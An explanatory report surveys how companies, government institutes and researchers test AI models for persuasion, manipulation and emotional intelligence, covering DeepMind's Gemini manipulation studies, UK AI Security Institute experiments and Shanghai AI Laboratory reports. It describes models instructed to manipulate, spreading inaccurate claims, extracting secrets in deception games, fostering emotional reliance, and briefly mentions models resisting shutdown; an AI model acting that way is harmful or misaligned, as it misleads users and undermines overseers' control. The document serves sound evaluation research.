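# Who tests AI models for persuasion and emotional intelligence

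## What is measured when persuasion and emotional intelligence are tested?

A large language model is a program that produces text, including the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People now ask these chatbots about money, illness, politics and their marriages, which gives the models some influence over them. AI companies, government institutes, universities and a few private enthusiasts therefore test how much influence the models have, and what kind. Some tests measure persuasion, which is whether a model can change what a person believes or does. Others measure emotional intelligence, which is whether a model can work out what someone feels and respond well to it. Separately, researchers have begun to study users who become attached to a chatbot.

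### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

Much of the vocabulary comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, which later based its own manipulation tests on their scheme. The scheme separates different kinds of influence. Coercion gives a person an irresistible incentive, such as a threat of bodily harm. Exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist.

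Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. A chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for logging off manipulates without deceiving, since the user need not end up believing anything untrue.

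In practice, the two kinds of persuasion mix. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some say it bypasses reason, others treat it as trickery or as pressure, and a minority doubt that anyone can define it. Ordinary cases are hard for these accounts to explain. For instance, if manipulation has to be hidden, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, because the victim can usually see what is going on.

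This is a practical problem for testers, because the number of manipulative messages they count depends on which tactics they list as manipulative. A list can also misclassify particular cases. Making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan is perhaps not manipulation, but a tester who counts every appeal to guilt will include it.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two ways persuasion can hurt someone. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which undermines a person's autonomy even if the decision turns out well. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or action. They argue that rational persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, a model might give someone honest reasons to eat a healthier diet, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. They focus on process harm, partly because outcomes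 vary so much between people. Advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is underweight. Experiments can't settle whether someone manipulated into a good decision has been harmed, because that is a moral question.

### Efficacy and propensity

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. Propensity is the rate at which a model produces manipulative tactics, and efficacy is the change in people's beliefs or behaviour after contact with the model.

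Suppose an energy company has two chatbots each try to persuade 100 customers to switch to a new tariff. Another 100 customers only read a leaflet, and 2 of them switch. The first chatbot invents a deadline or plays on guilt in 80 of its conversations, and 2 customers switch. The second calmly explains the prices, and 30 switch. The first chatbot has a high propensity to manipulate but no measurable efficacy, because just as many customers switched after reading the leaflet. The second has a propensity of zero but high efficacy, so it does more financial harm than the first if the new tariff is a bad deal.

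In DeepMind's experiments with 10,101 people, a model instructed to manipulate used far more manipulative tactics than one given only a goal, but it often changed no more minds. Testers therefore can't safely infer how many minds a model changes from how often it uses manipulative tactics, or the reverse. Efficacy also includes every changed mind, whatever changed it, so a high score alone doesn't prove manipulation, because a model that persuades people with accurate evidence scores well too.

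Propensity can also mean whether a model agrees to try at all, and a refusal can be mistaken for a lack of ability. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. One test required each model to write paragraphs in support of false claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it scored poorly because it corrected the claim instead of defending it in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Its score was low because it was often unwilling to defend false claims, even though its ability to do so was among the highest.

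### Emotional intelligence

*Does Emotional Intelligence have a “Dark” Side?* (Davis and Nichols, 2016) defines emotional intelligence broadly as competence in perceiving, understanding and regulating one's own and other people's emotions. Psychologists measure it in people by two methods whose results barely agree.

An ability test sets problems and scores the answers. The most widely used is the 141-item Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). Some items show a face and ask how strongly it expresses various emotions. Another, given as an example in *The Three Models of Emotional Intelligence and Performance*, asks test-takers to rate from 1 to 5 how helpful tension, surprise and joy might be to someone about to meet their in-laws for the first time. Because the right answer to such a question can't be calculated, answers are scored by how well they agree with those of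 either a sample of 5,000 people or 21 experts, as *Emotional intelligence and academic performance in first and final year medical students* explains.

The alternative is a self-report questionnaire, in which people rate how far they agree with statements about themselves. *Validity evidence for the Hamburg multiple mini-interview*, a study of medical school applicants, quotes the item "I can deal effectively with people." The researchers sent out the questionnaire three months after the admission interviews, because applicants tend to flatter themselves when they think a place depends on their answers. Even honest answers measure something other than ability, since self-ratings predict ability scores poorly, according to *TIE*, which presents another ability test.

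Only the ability test makes much sense for a language model, because a chatbot's agreement that it deals effectively with people is no evidence that it does. But ability tests also have problems. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, found that on most MSCEIT items, the people with the strongest ability were not the most likely to choose the "most correct" answer. And where answers are scored by agreement with the majority, a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing should do well. Its score may show that it knows what people usually say about feelings, but doesn't establish how it would treat an upset user. The tests also don't measure whether it feels anything.

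A high score doesn't mean good intentions either. In *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*, Stéphane Côté of the University of Toronto and colleagues predicted that knowing how to regulate emotions would make generous people more helpful and selfish people more harmful. Two studies supported this prediction. In the second, with 252 participants, people with Machiavellian tendencies treated others worse if they had more of this knowledge.

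Davis and Nichols reviewed 34 articles on such effects and concluded that the harm was often indirect and depended on the person's existing traits. They left out studies that found no significant harm, so their review cannot show how common the effect is. Later evidence is also patchy. *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition*, which compared people in Germany and China, found the most manipulative tactics among people who had dark personality traits and were good at recognizing emotions, but the pattern varied with gender and culture. Still, the basic point seems sound, because comforting a frightened person and exploiting their fear both require noticing it.

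Emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to a chatbot or dependence on it, belongs under a separate heading because it is something that happens to the user. Anna Gausen, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, separates persuasion and deception from what she calls relationship-seeking, in which a model encourages people to treat it as a social partner. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), she reported that users in a month-long study sought out AI companionship more even as they enjoyed it less. That could happen to someone whose opinions the chatbot never changed. Still, persuasion, emotional intelligence and emotional reliance can reinforce one another. El-Sayed and colleagues list trust and rapport among the mechanisms of persuasion, and note that both make people more open to good arguments and to manipulation.

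### Four kinds of test

The cheapest test is a fixed set of questions. The tester sends every model the same prompts and either compares the replies with an answer key or has an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria) grade them. Such a test can show whether a model refuses to write a scam letter, or whether it agrees with experts about a character's feelings. Anyone can repeat it within hours of a new model's release. The judge makes mistakes, though. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that theirs agreed with human verdicts 77% of the time on one task. The test also can't measure whether a model's reply changes a reader's mind, because no reader takes part.

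In tests with simulated users, a second model plays the human side, and the tester watches what happens over several turns. In one of the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, the model under test spends five rounds urging a simulated person to eat less meat, and that person fills in a questionnaire about their intentions after the first and last rounds. Tests of this kind can catch tactics that emerge only as a conversation goes on, but they cannot show that a human would have reacted the same way.

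There is good reason to doubt that simulated users respond to persuasion as real people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and mark the replies that changed their view. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, and had eight models play the original poster. Agreement between the models' verdicts and the real ones was between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals, which is a problem if the aim is to detect emotional manipulation. They also agreed with one another much more than with the humans, so adding a second simulated user would not necessarily correct the errors of the first. The study covered only single replies, and simulated users might do better or worse over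 a long exchange.

Games between models overlap with simulated conversations, since the opponent is again a model playing a part, but they end in an act that a computer can detect. OpenAI devised the two best known. In MakeMeSay, one model has to get another to say a secret codeword without realising that it is the codeword. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and tries to get a donation from a target who has $100. These games have the advantage of not relying on a simulated person's account of its own beliefs, but skill at steering small talk towards a codeword may have little to do with skill at changing someone's vote. Refusals also distort the results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero.

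*LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review, counts 30 automated methods that involve no human participants, but these tests do not appear to all measure the same thing. Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked models on nine tests, eight of which gave stable results. The average correlation between those eight rankings was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the five most advanced models, which regulators worry about most, the average was zero. The team had adapted every test to a common setup with the same simulated person, so the original versions might agree somewhat more or less. Even so, calling a model "the most persuasive" means little without naming the test.

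Human-subject experiments are the most expensive tests. People talk to the model, and the researchers compare them with a control group who read a leaflet, talk to someone else or do nothing. The researchers assign people to the groups at random so that they can attribute the difference between the groups to the model. Gausen calls such trials the gold standard because influence depends on who the user is, what they already thought and how long the exchange lasts.

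Studies with human participants also have limits. Researchers must not do participants real harm, so Akbulut and colleagues had to use invented investment funds and food supplements. Participants who expect someone to try to influence them may be more resistant. Recruitment takes time, and the developer may well replace the model in the meantime. Short sessions with paid volunteers are also weak evidence of how a model would affect a lonely user over a year. Gausen lists two further methods that fill some of these gaps: red teaming, in which experts try to provoke bad behaviour, and the study of real chat logs.

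### Who does the testing

Developers have the best access. They can test a model before anyone else sees it, and they hold the logs of what users later say to it. They can also test a helpful-only model, a version with less training to refuse harmful requests, to measure what the model could do if it didn't refuse. But a developer has a product to sell, and it decides which results go into the system card, the report it publishes with a model. An employer can also influence research in less obvious ways. El-Sayed and colleagues say they focused on remedies that developers can apply, rather than those for governments and civil society, because their lead authors work in industry.

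A government institute has no chatbot to sell and can afford large experiments. Gausen's team at the AI Security Institute has studied nearly 100,000 people. But an institute usually needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

University researchers mostly test models that are already on the market. These models can refuse tasks, so their scores reflect willingness as well as ability. The researchers publish their methods in detail, but academic careers reward striking findings more than dull ones. Money is also often short. Dementaviciute and colleagues, at universities in Belgium, the Netherlands and Lithuania, found that a limit on message length had made one of their nine tests unreliable, but they could not afford to rerun it in full without the limit.

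Independent non-profits are in much the same position, although some get early access by agreement with a developer. Many depend on donors who already worry about AI and will be more interested in a finding of danger than in a finding of none. Hobbyist benchmark makers pay for access to released models themselves, which in practice limits them to question sets and simulated conversations. They can publish a score within days of a model's release without anyone's permission. Usually nobody reviews their work beforehand, and one person may choose the questions and the judge according to taste.

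## Which government and public bodies test persuasion?

The largest published experiments on AI persuasion come from the UK's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in November 2023. In a 2026 job advertisement, the institute described a Human Influence team that studies persuasion, manipulation, deception, flattery and people's relationships with chatbots. The team mainly runs experiments with human participants, according to the institute's *Our Research Agenda*. China's state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests persuasion, but its latest report relied on models persuading other models.

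### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Researchers from the institute and four universities ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025 to find out which features of a chatbot make it persuasive (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). They released the results that July in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and *Science* published them in December.

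For each conversation, a participant received one issue at random from a politically balanced set of 707 and rated their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with one of 19 models, instructed to persuade them of a set position, and rated the statements again. A control group gave the same ratings but had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If people who talked to a model averaged 60 and the control group averaged 50, the effect was 10 percentage points.

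The effect was about 9 points in the average condition. GPT-4o moved people 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word text, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

To isolate the effect of a model's size, the researchers gave the same conversation training to open models, whose files anyone can download and modify. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build these models added 1.8 points of persuasion. Commercial models showed no reliable trend. Each company has its own, mostly secret, way of doing post-training, which teaches a model that has already learned from a mass of text to behave as a chatbot. Post-training seems to matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though outsiders believe the two are equally large. The researchers'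 trend line predicts a gain of 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The team also tried two kinds of post-training of its own. In one, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this made no reliable difference. For the other, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how far each possible reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the open models' effect. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. The small model's result is more worrying, because a company's safeguards can't restrain someone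 who trains a persuasive model on their own computers.

Persuasiveness also depended on the instructions. Each model received one of eight prompts, the plainest of which told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than any other instruction. Two techniques borrowed from human campaigners did worse than the plain prompt: appealing to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out a person's views at length before arguing.

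The success of the facts prompt suggests that checkable claims may explain the other results. Methods that made models more persuasive generally also made them produce more of these claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the facts prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. The link looks strong, with an average correlation of 0.76, but the comparison covered only eight prompts and the uncertainty range was 0.05 to 0.99.

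### Does it help to know the user?

Many people expect AI persuasion to be dangerous because a model could tailor its arguments to each voter (microtargeting). Earlier research had suggested that personalisation works, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested it in three ways. In the first experiment, they showed some models the participant's opening rating and written reasons for it. Later, they used such data, plus nine further details such as age, education, ideology and party, in training both the models and the system that chose between draft replies.

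Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and every version of it added less than 1 point. With so many participants, the gain is very unlikely to be chance, but it is a small fraction of the gain from the facts prompt. The UK AI Security Institute therefore ranks the volume of information well above microtargeting in *How do AI models persuade?*, its summary for general readers.

This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot holding a voter's profile will argue far better than one without it, but weaker evidence against tailoring in general. Even the "non-personalised" models adapted to what each participant typed, so the experiments measured only what the additional data contributed. Those data were also limited, and a company with years of someone's private messages would know much more than their age and party. Campaigns use personal data to decide whom to contact as well as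 what to say, and an experiment that assigns issues at random can't measure the value of choosing the right audience.

The dispute therefore isn't settled, but anyone who thinks personalisation is the main danger now has to explain why three separate methods had so little effect.

### More claims, more of them false

The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, then used a version with web search to rate each claim's accuracy. To check these ratings, two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their average scores agreed well with the model's. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

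The share of accurate claims fell under the facts prompt, which pushed models hardest to inform. With that prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o also made many more inaccurate claims than the older, less persuasive version. The researchers then picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training. These had an effect of 15.9 points, and 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate.

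The evidence is against the idea that the models persuade people by lying. Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims were also not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The institute suggests that a model asked for a great many facts may run out of reliable ones and start using less reliable ones.

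More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on persuasive conversations made models more accurate without making them more persuasive. But the UK AI Security Institute's later overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), lists size among the factors that reduce accuracy. It also presents persuasiveness as rising with size among commercial models, although the original analysis found no reliable trend.

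### Chatbots against human experts

If persuasion depends on the number of claims made, a chatbot has an advantage over a person, who has to think of each claim and type it out. Many of the same researchers tested this directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They released the study in June 2026 and revised it in November.

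The first three experiments used ten UK policy questions. Each participant rated a position, had a text conversation with a person or a model without being told which, and then rated the position again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, which accounted for the effect of simply having a conversation. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and all received the facts prompt that had worked best in the earlier study.

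The researchers sought out strong human opponents. They ran a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth. They hired professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the policy positions. The most persuasive people in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

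| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. Of the people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. To check for exceptional individuals, the researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and found none who was reliably better than the AI. The AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants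 they examined, which fits the earlier finding that one fact-heavy approach works on most people without much tailoring.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The researchers wanted to know whether debaters could improve by studying the AI that beat them, as chess players had. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could talk to the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their earlier conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's view, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

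Afterwards they wrote somewhat longer messages containing 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1 point, which is small enough to be chance. Against the models in the same experiment they trailed by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching. (The smaller lead of 4.6 in the table comes from averaging the AI's results over three experiments.)

The gap closed when the researchers made the AI write shorter messages and reply more slowly. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied almost instantly. In a separate condition, the researchers limited the models to messages of about the debaters' length and made them wait about a minute and a half before replying. The estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was then zero, with a margin of error of under 2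 points either way.

The tie is the best evidence for the cause of the AI's advantage. If the models had won through better judgement about people or more skilful phrasing, some of their lead should have remained under the limit. The limit mainly reduced how much information they could give, and their claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it. Both ratings fell much further than ratings of how well the AI understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference between humans and AI.

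This explanation has gaps. The limit changed speed and length together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The researchers also don't know why extra claims help. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader, or readers might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility is the most worrying, and participants were poor judges of what they read. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the conversation was inaccurate.

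The rules of the experiment also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign worker could paste in a prepared paragraph full of statistics and recover some of the lost speed. The experiment therefore compares a chatbot with a person composing everything live, which is the hardest case for the person. It also covers only text conversations between strangers, and a voter may respond differently to a friend or to someone on the doorstep.

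Even when slowed, the AI did as well as championship debaters who had spent hours studying it. Speed explains the AI's lead over them, but not its ability to match them without that advantage.

### Asking for money

In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked participants to donate money, because people lose nothing by changing a survey answer. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers, or to a model about an unrelated subject. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, an approach that had worked well in earlier research.

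Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3p more after talking to Claude and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser, which is the basis for the headline claim that AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference between Claude and the canvassers is more reliable. Claude persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who did.

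The sums were tiny, and participants had only just received the money as a bonus. The test shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond stated opinions, but not that a chatbot could talk someone into a monthly payment from their own bank account.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same issues five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Donors received another £1 about four and a half months after the original test, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Unlike the main experiments, the follow-up had no analysis plan registered in advance. Its results are still plausible given the 2025 study, in which well over a third of the effect remained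 after one month. A single conversation appears to have a small effect after most of a year. Neither study tested the effect of talking to the same chatbot every day.

### Secrets, elections and unpublished tests

The institute also studies deception, using a game described in *Our Research Agenda*. A "detective" chats with a "target" and tries to work out the target's gender. The target has instructions either to be honest or to lie, and an AI can take either role. Gender stands in for the kind of secret a fraudster might want, so the researchers can run the study without exposing anyone to real harm.

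Gausen said in her 2025 talk that 16,000 people had played social deduction games of this type, with an incentive to withhold information from AI partners. She described AI systems as "superhuman" at extracting secrets. But she gave no scores, and no public paper on the games had been found by December 2026, so outsiders can't tell how large the advantage was or which models had it.

The institute also studied chatbots that had not been told to persuade. In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users had asked one about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters. The institute then ran two randomised trials comparing people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same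 amount. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that other studies have had less reassuring results. Still, the contrast with the persuasion experiments suggests that a chatbot's effect on people's beliefs depends a great deal on its instructions.

The team's other work includes the month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots admit to being AI when asked, and research on how the wording of a question encourages flattery.

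The UK AI Security Institute doesn't appear to publish a routine persuasion score for each new model. Its list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, includes evaluations of named models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, but they concern hacking. None of the posts announces a persuasion test of a named model before its release. The institute does test unreleased models and says it keeps some of its methods and aims secret, so it may run such tests privately. Its published persuasion work consists of large, slow studies, which explain well how AI persuasion works but provide little information about the newest models. The most recent models in the 2026 study, such as GPT-5.4, already have successors.

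### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory includes persuasion in a series of reports on dangerous abilities, alongside hacking and self-replication. It published the first, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), in July. In one experiment, models talked to people about nine controversial topics and tried to shift their opinions in a set direction. The researchers measured how far opinions shifted and how often an attempt succeeded. More capable models did better. The weaker persuaders drew more neutral or negative reactions and often hardened the view they were trying to change.

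The first report also introduced a "yellow zone", an early warning for models that succeed in more than 60% of their attempts, and the researchers placed current models there. The laboratory proposed this grading itself, although some secondary accounts credit it to the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit.

The grade depends heavily on whether the audience is people or other models. In equivalent settings, other models were persuaded 76% of the time and people only 51%. Only the first figure is above the 60% line, so on the human results alone the average model would not have been in the yellow zone. The laboratory's researchers sensibly concluded that models can't replace people in this kind of risk assessment.

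The next edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless relied on models for its new results and only summarised the earlier human experiment. It tested whether ten newly released models could persuade simulated voters. Success rates ranged from 82% to 99% when the models tried to reverse a voter's attitude, and from 65% to 94% when they tried to change how a voter would vote.

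All ten models would therefore be over the 60% line on both tests, so the warning wouldn't help anyone decide which one needs closer attention. (Liu and colleagues assign no yellow-zone grades in their persuasion results.) The attitude test also counts any movement in the intended direction as a success, however slight. The two tests also differ on which models are dangerous. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 had the lowest success rate at reversing attitudes and the highest at changing votes. Dementaviciute and colleagues found the same problem when they compared nine automated tests.

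Liu and colleagues conclude that today's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are much more persuasive than earlier generations. They may be right, but persuading a simulated voter is poor evidence for it, because the laboratory had already found that models are easily persuaded.

The results are more useful as a measure of how easily AI systems are persuaded, which matters because companies increasingly let AI agents deal with one another without a person present. Liu and colleagues attribute this susceptibility to training that rewards models for pleasing users. To try to correct it, they used 9,566 records of human behaviour to train two models from Alibaba's Qwen family to reason about persuasion as people with different personalities might, and to maintain strong opinions. The larger model's opinions then shifted about half as much as before. They report a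 62% reduction for the smaller model, although the eight results they list give a figure nearer 60%. Neither model lost general ability on the benchmarks they checked.

The laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have since issued a second version of the framework behind these reports. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives its date as July 2026. It is a risk management guide and does not report new persuasion tests.

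### Other national institutes

The US counterpart to the UK institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The two bodies jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024, but the UK institute's announcements of those tests do not mention persuasion. Their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, published in July 2026, dealt with hacking.

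National institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 the UK institute announced a joint exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Fraud is the closest of these to persuasion, because a scam has to convince somebody, but a test of whether an agent will help with fraud can be run without a victim and so may not measure whether anyone is convinced. The network's 2026 meetings covered good practice in measurement generally.

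None of the international projects on the UK institute's list tests persuasion. The list covers only joint work, so it doesn't show whether the US center or the institutes of Japan, South Korea and Singapore have published persuasion tests of their own. The EU's AI Office has a different role, supervising developers' legal duties.

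## How does Google DeepMind test for harmful manipulation?

Unlike the UK institute, Google DeepMind publishes manipulation results for individual models when it releases them. The company, which develops Google's Gemini models, has people talk to a Gemini model instructed to change their minds. It judges the results against a danger level it introduced in September 2025. Its researchers have described the method in detail, but neither the company's safety rules nor its published results for the Gemini 3 series include the score that would trigger an alert.

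### The danger level

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's set of rules for spotting models that could do severe harm. For each kind of danger, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, the company defines a "critical capability level", the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm without safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in the third version of the framework, on 22 September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the same update covered models that might try to stop people from shutting them down.

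Under Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably follow. The harm must also go beyond what people could do without generative AI. A chatbot that talks one person into a bad investment doesn't qualify. The definition contains no numbers, so the company has to use its judgement in applying it.

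Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a form of misuse, and worries that someone will deliberately use Gemini to influence people on a large scale. So in its tests, the company tells the model to manipulate people, as a malicious user would. Because of this focus on misuse, the level isn't designed for a chatbot that manipulates people without being asked.

Google DeepMind calls the level "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and it warns that the level may change substantially. It still checks new models against the level.

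It also sets an alert threshold below the danger level, to warn that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If a model crosses the threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the danger level and writes a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. But if the company decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the danger level, the plan may include changing the threshold. This is defensible because the first threshold for a new kind of test is partly a guess, but outsiders who don't know the threshold can't tell whether it has changed.

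Version 3.1, released on 17 April 2026, kept the November 2025 wording of the manipulation level. It was the only version released without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk. Its main addition was a lower tier of "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind set these levels for biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and for models that might escape human control, but not for manipulation. A model could therefore help fraudsters do significant damage without reaching any level in the framework.

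The framework also recommends how well developers should protect models at each level from theft. For manipulation, Google DeepMind recommends protection against insiders and well-funded criminals, but nothing strict enough to slow innovation much. It argues that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. The first claim is plausible, but the second is harder to reconcile with the UK experiments, in which people were poor at noticing inaccurate claims.

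### How the experiment works

Akbulut and colleagues give the fullest account of the tests in their March 2026 paper. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health, with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Google DeepMind (2026) calls these evaluations the foundation of its manipulation testing.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups of about equal size. Two groups chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The third, the control group, turned over on-screen cards with short written arguments. The cards favoured one answer, just as Gemini did. The experiment therefore compares two ways of delivering a one-sided case, and doesn't test either against balanced information.

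In both Gemini groups, the researchers gave the model a secret goal, but its other hidden instructions differed. With explicit steering, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics. With non-explicit steering, they didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A shop might give instructions like the second set to a sales assistant that is supposed to favour one product.

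In the policy task, people considered a national issue. Some Indian participants discussed whether to replace all farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment to every farming household. In the finance task, people believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health task, they compared two food supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one of which was more effective but had a higher risk of side effects.

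After the chat or the cards, participants gave their opinion again, and the researchers counted two kinds of change. A belief was strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the intended answer moved further that way. It flipped if someone who leaned against the intended answer crossed the midpoint of 50, so going from 49 to 51 is a flip but going from 10 to 45 isn't. Both measures count how many people moved, not how far, so readers can't compare them directly with the percentage-point effects in the UK experiments.

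The researchers then invited participants to act on their final opinion in two ways. They could sign a petition or ask to talk to a financial or health adviser, which cost nothing, and they could also use a bonus payment. In the policy task, they could donate some of a £3 bonus (or $3, or 180 rupees) to a campaign group. In the finance task, they could stake an additional bonus on their chosen investments and might double or halve it. In the health task, they could give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement.

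The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as participants learned at the end. To stop them from finding out sooner, the researchers didn't let them leave the browser window during the policy task. This made the donation test possible, but it also kept participants from looking things up, which is an ordinary defence against manipulation, so the experiment may overstate Gemini's influence.

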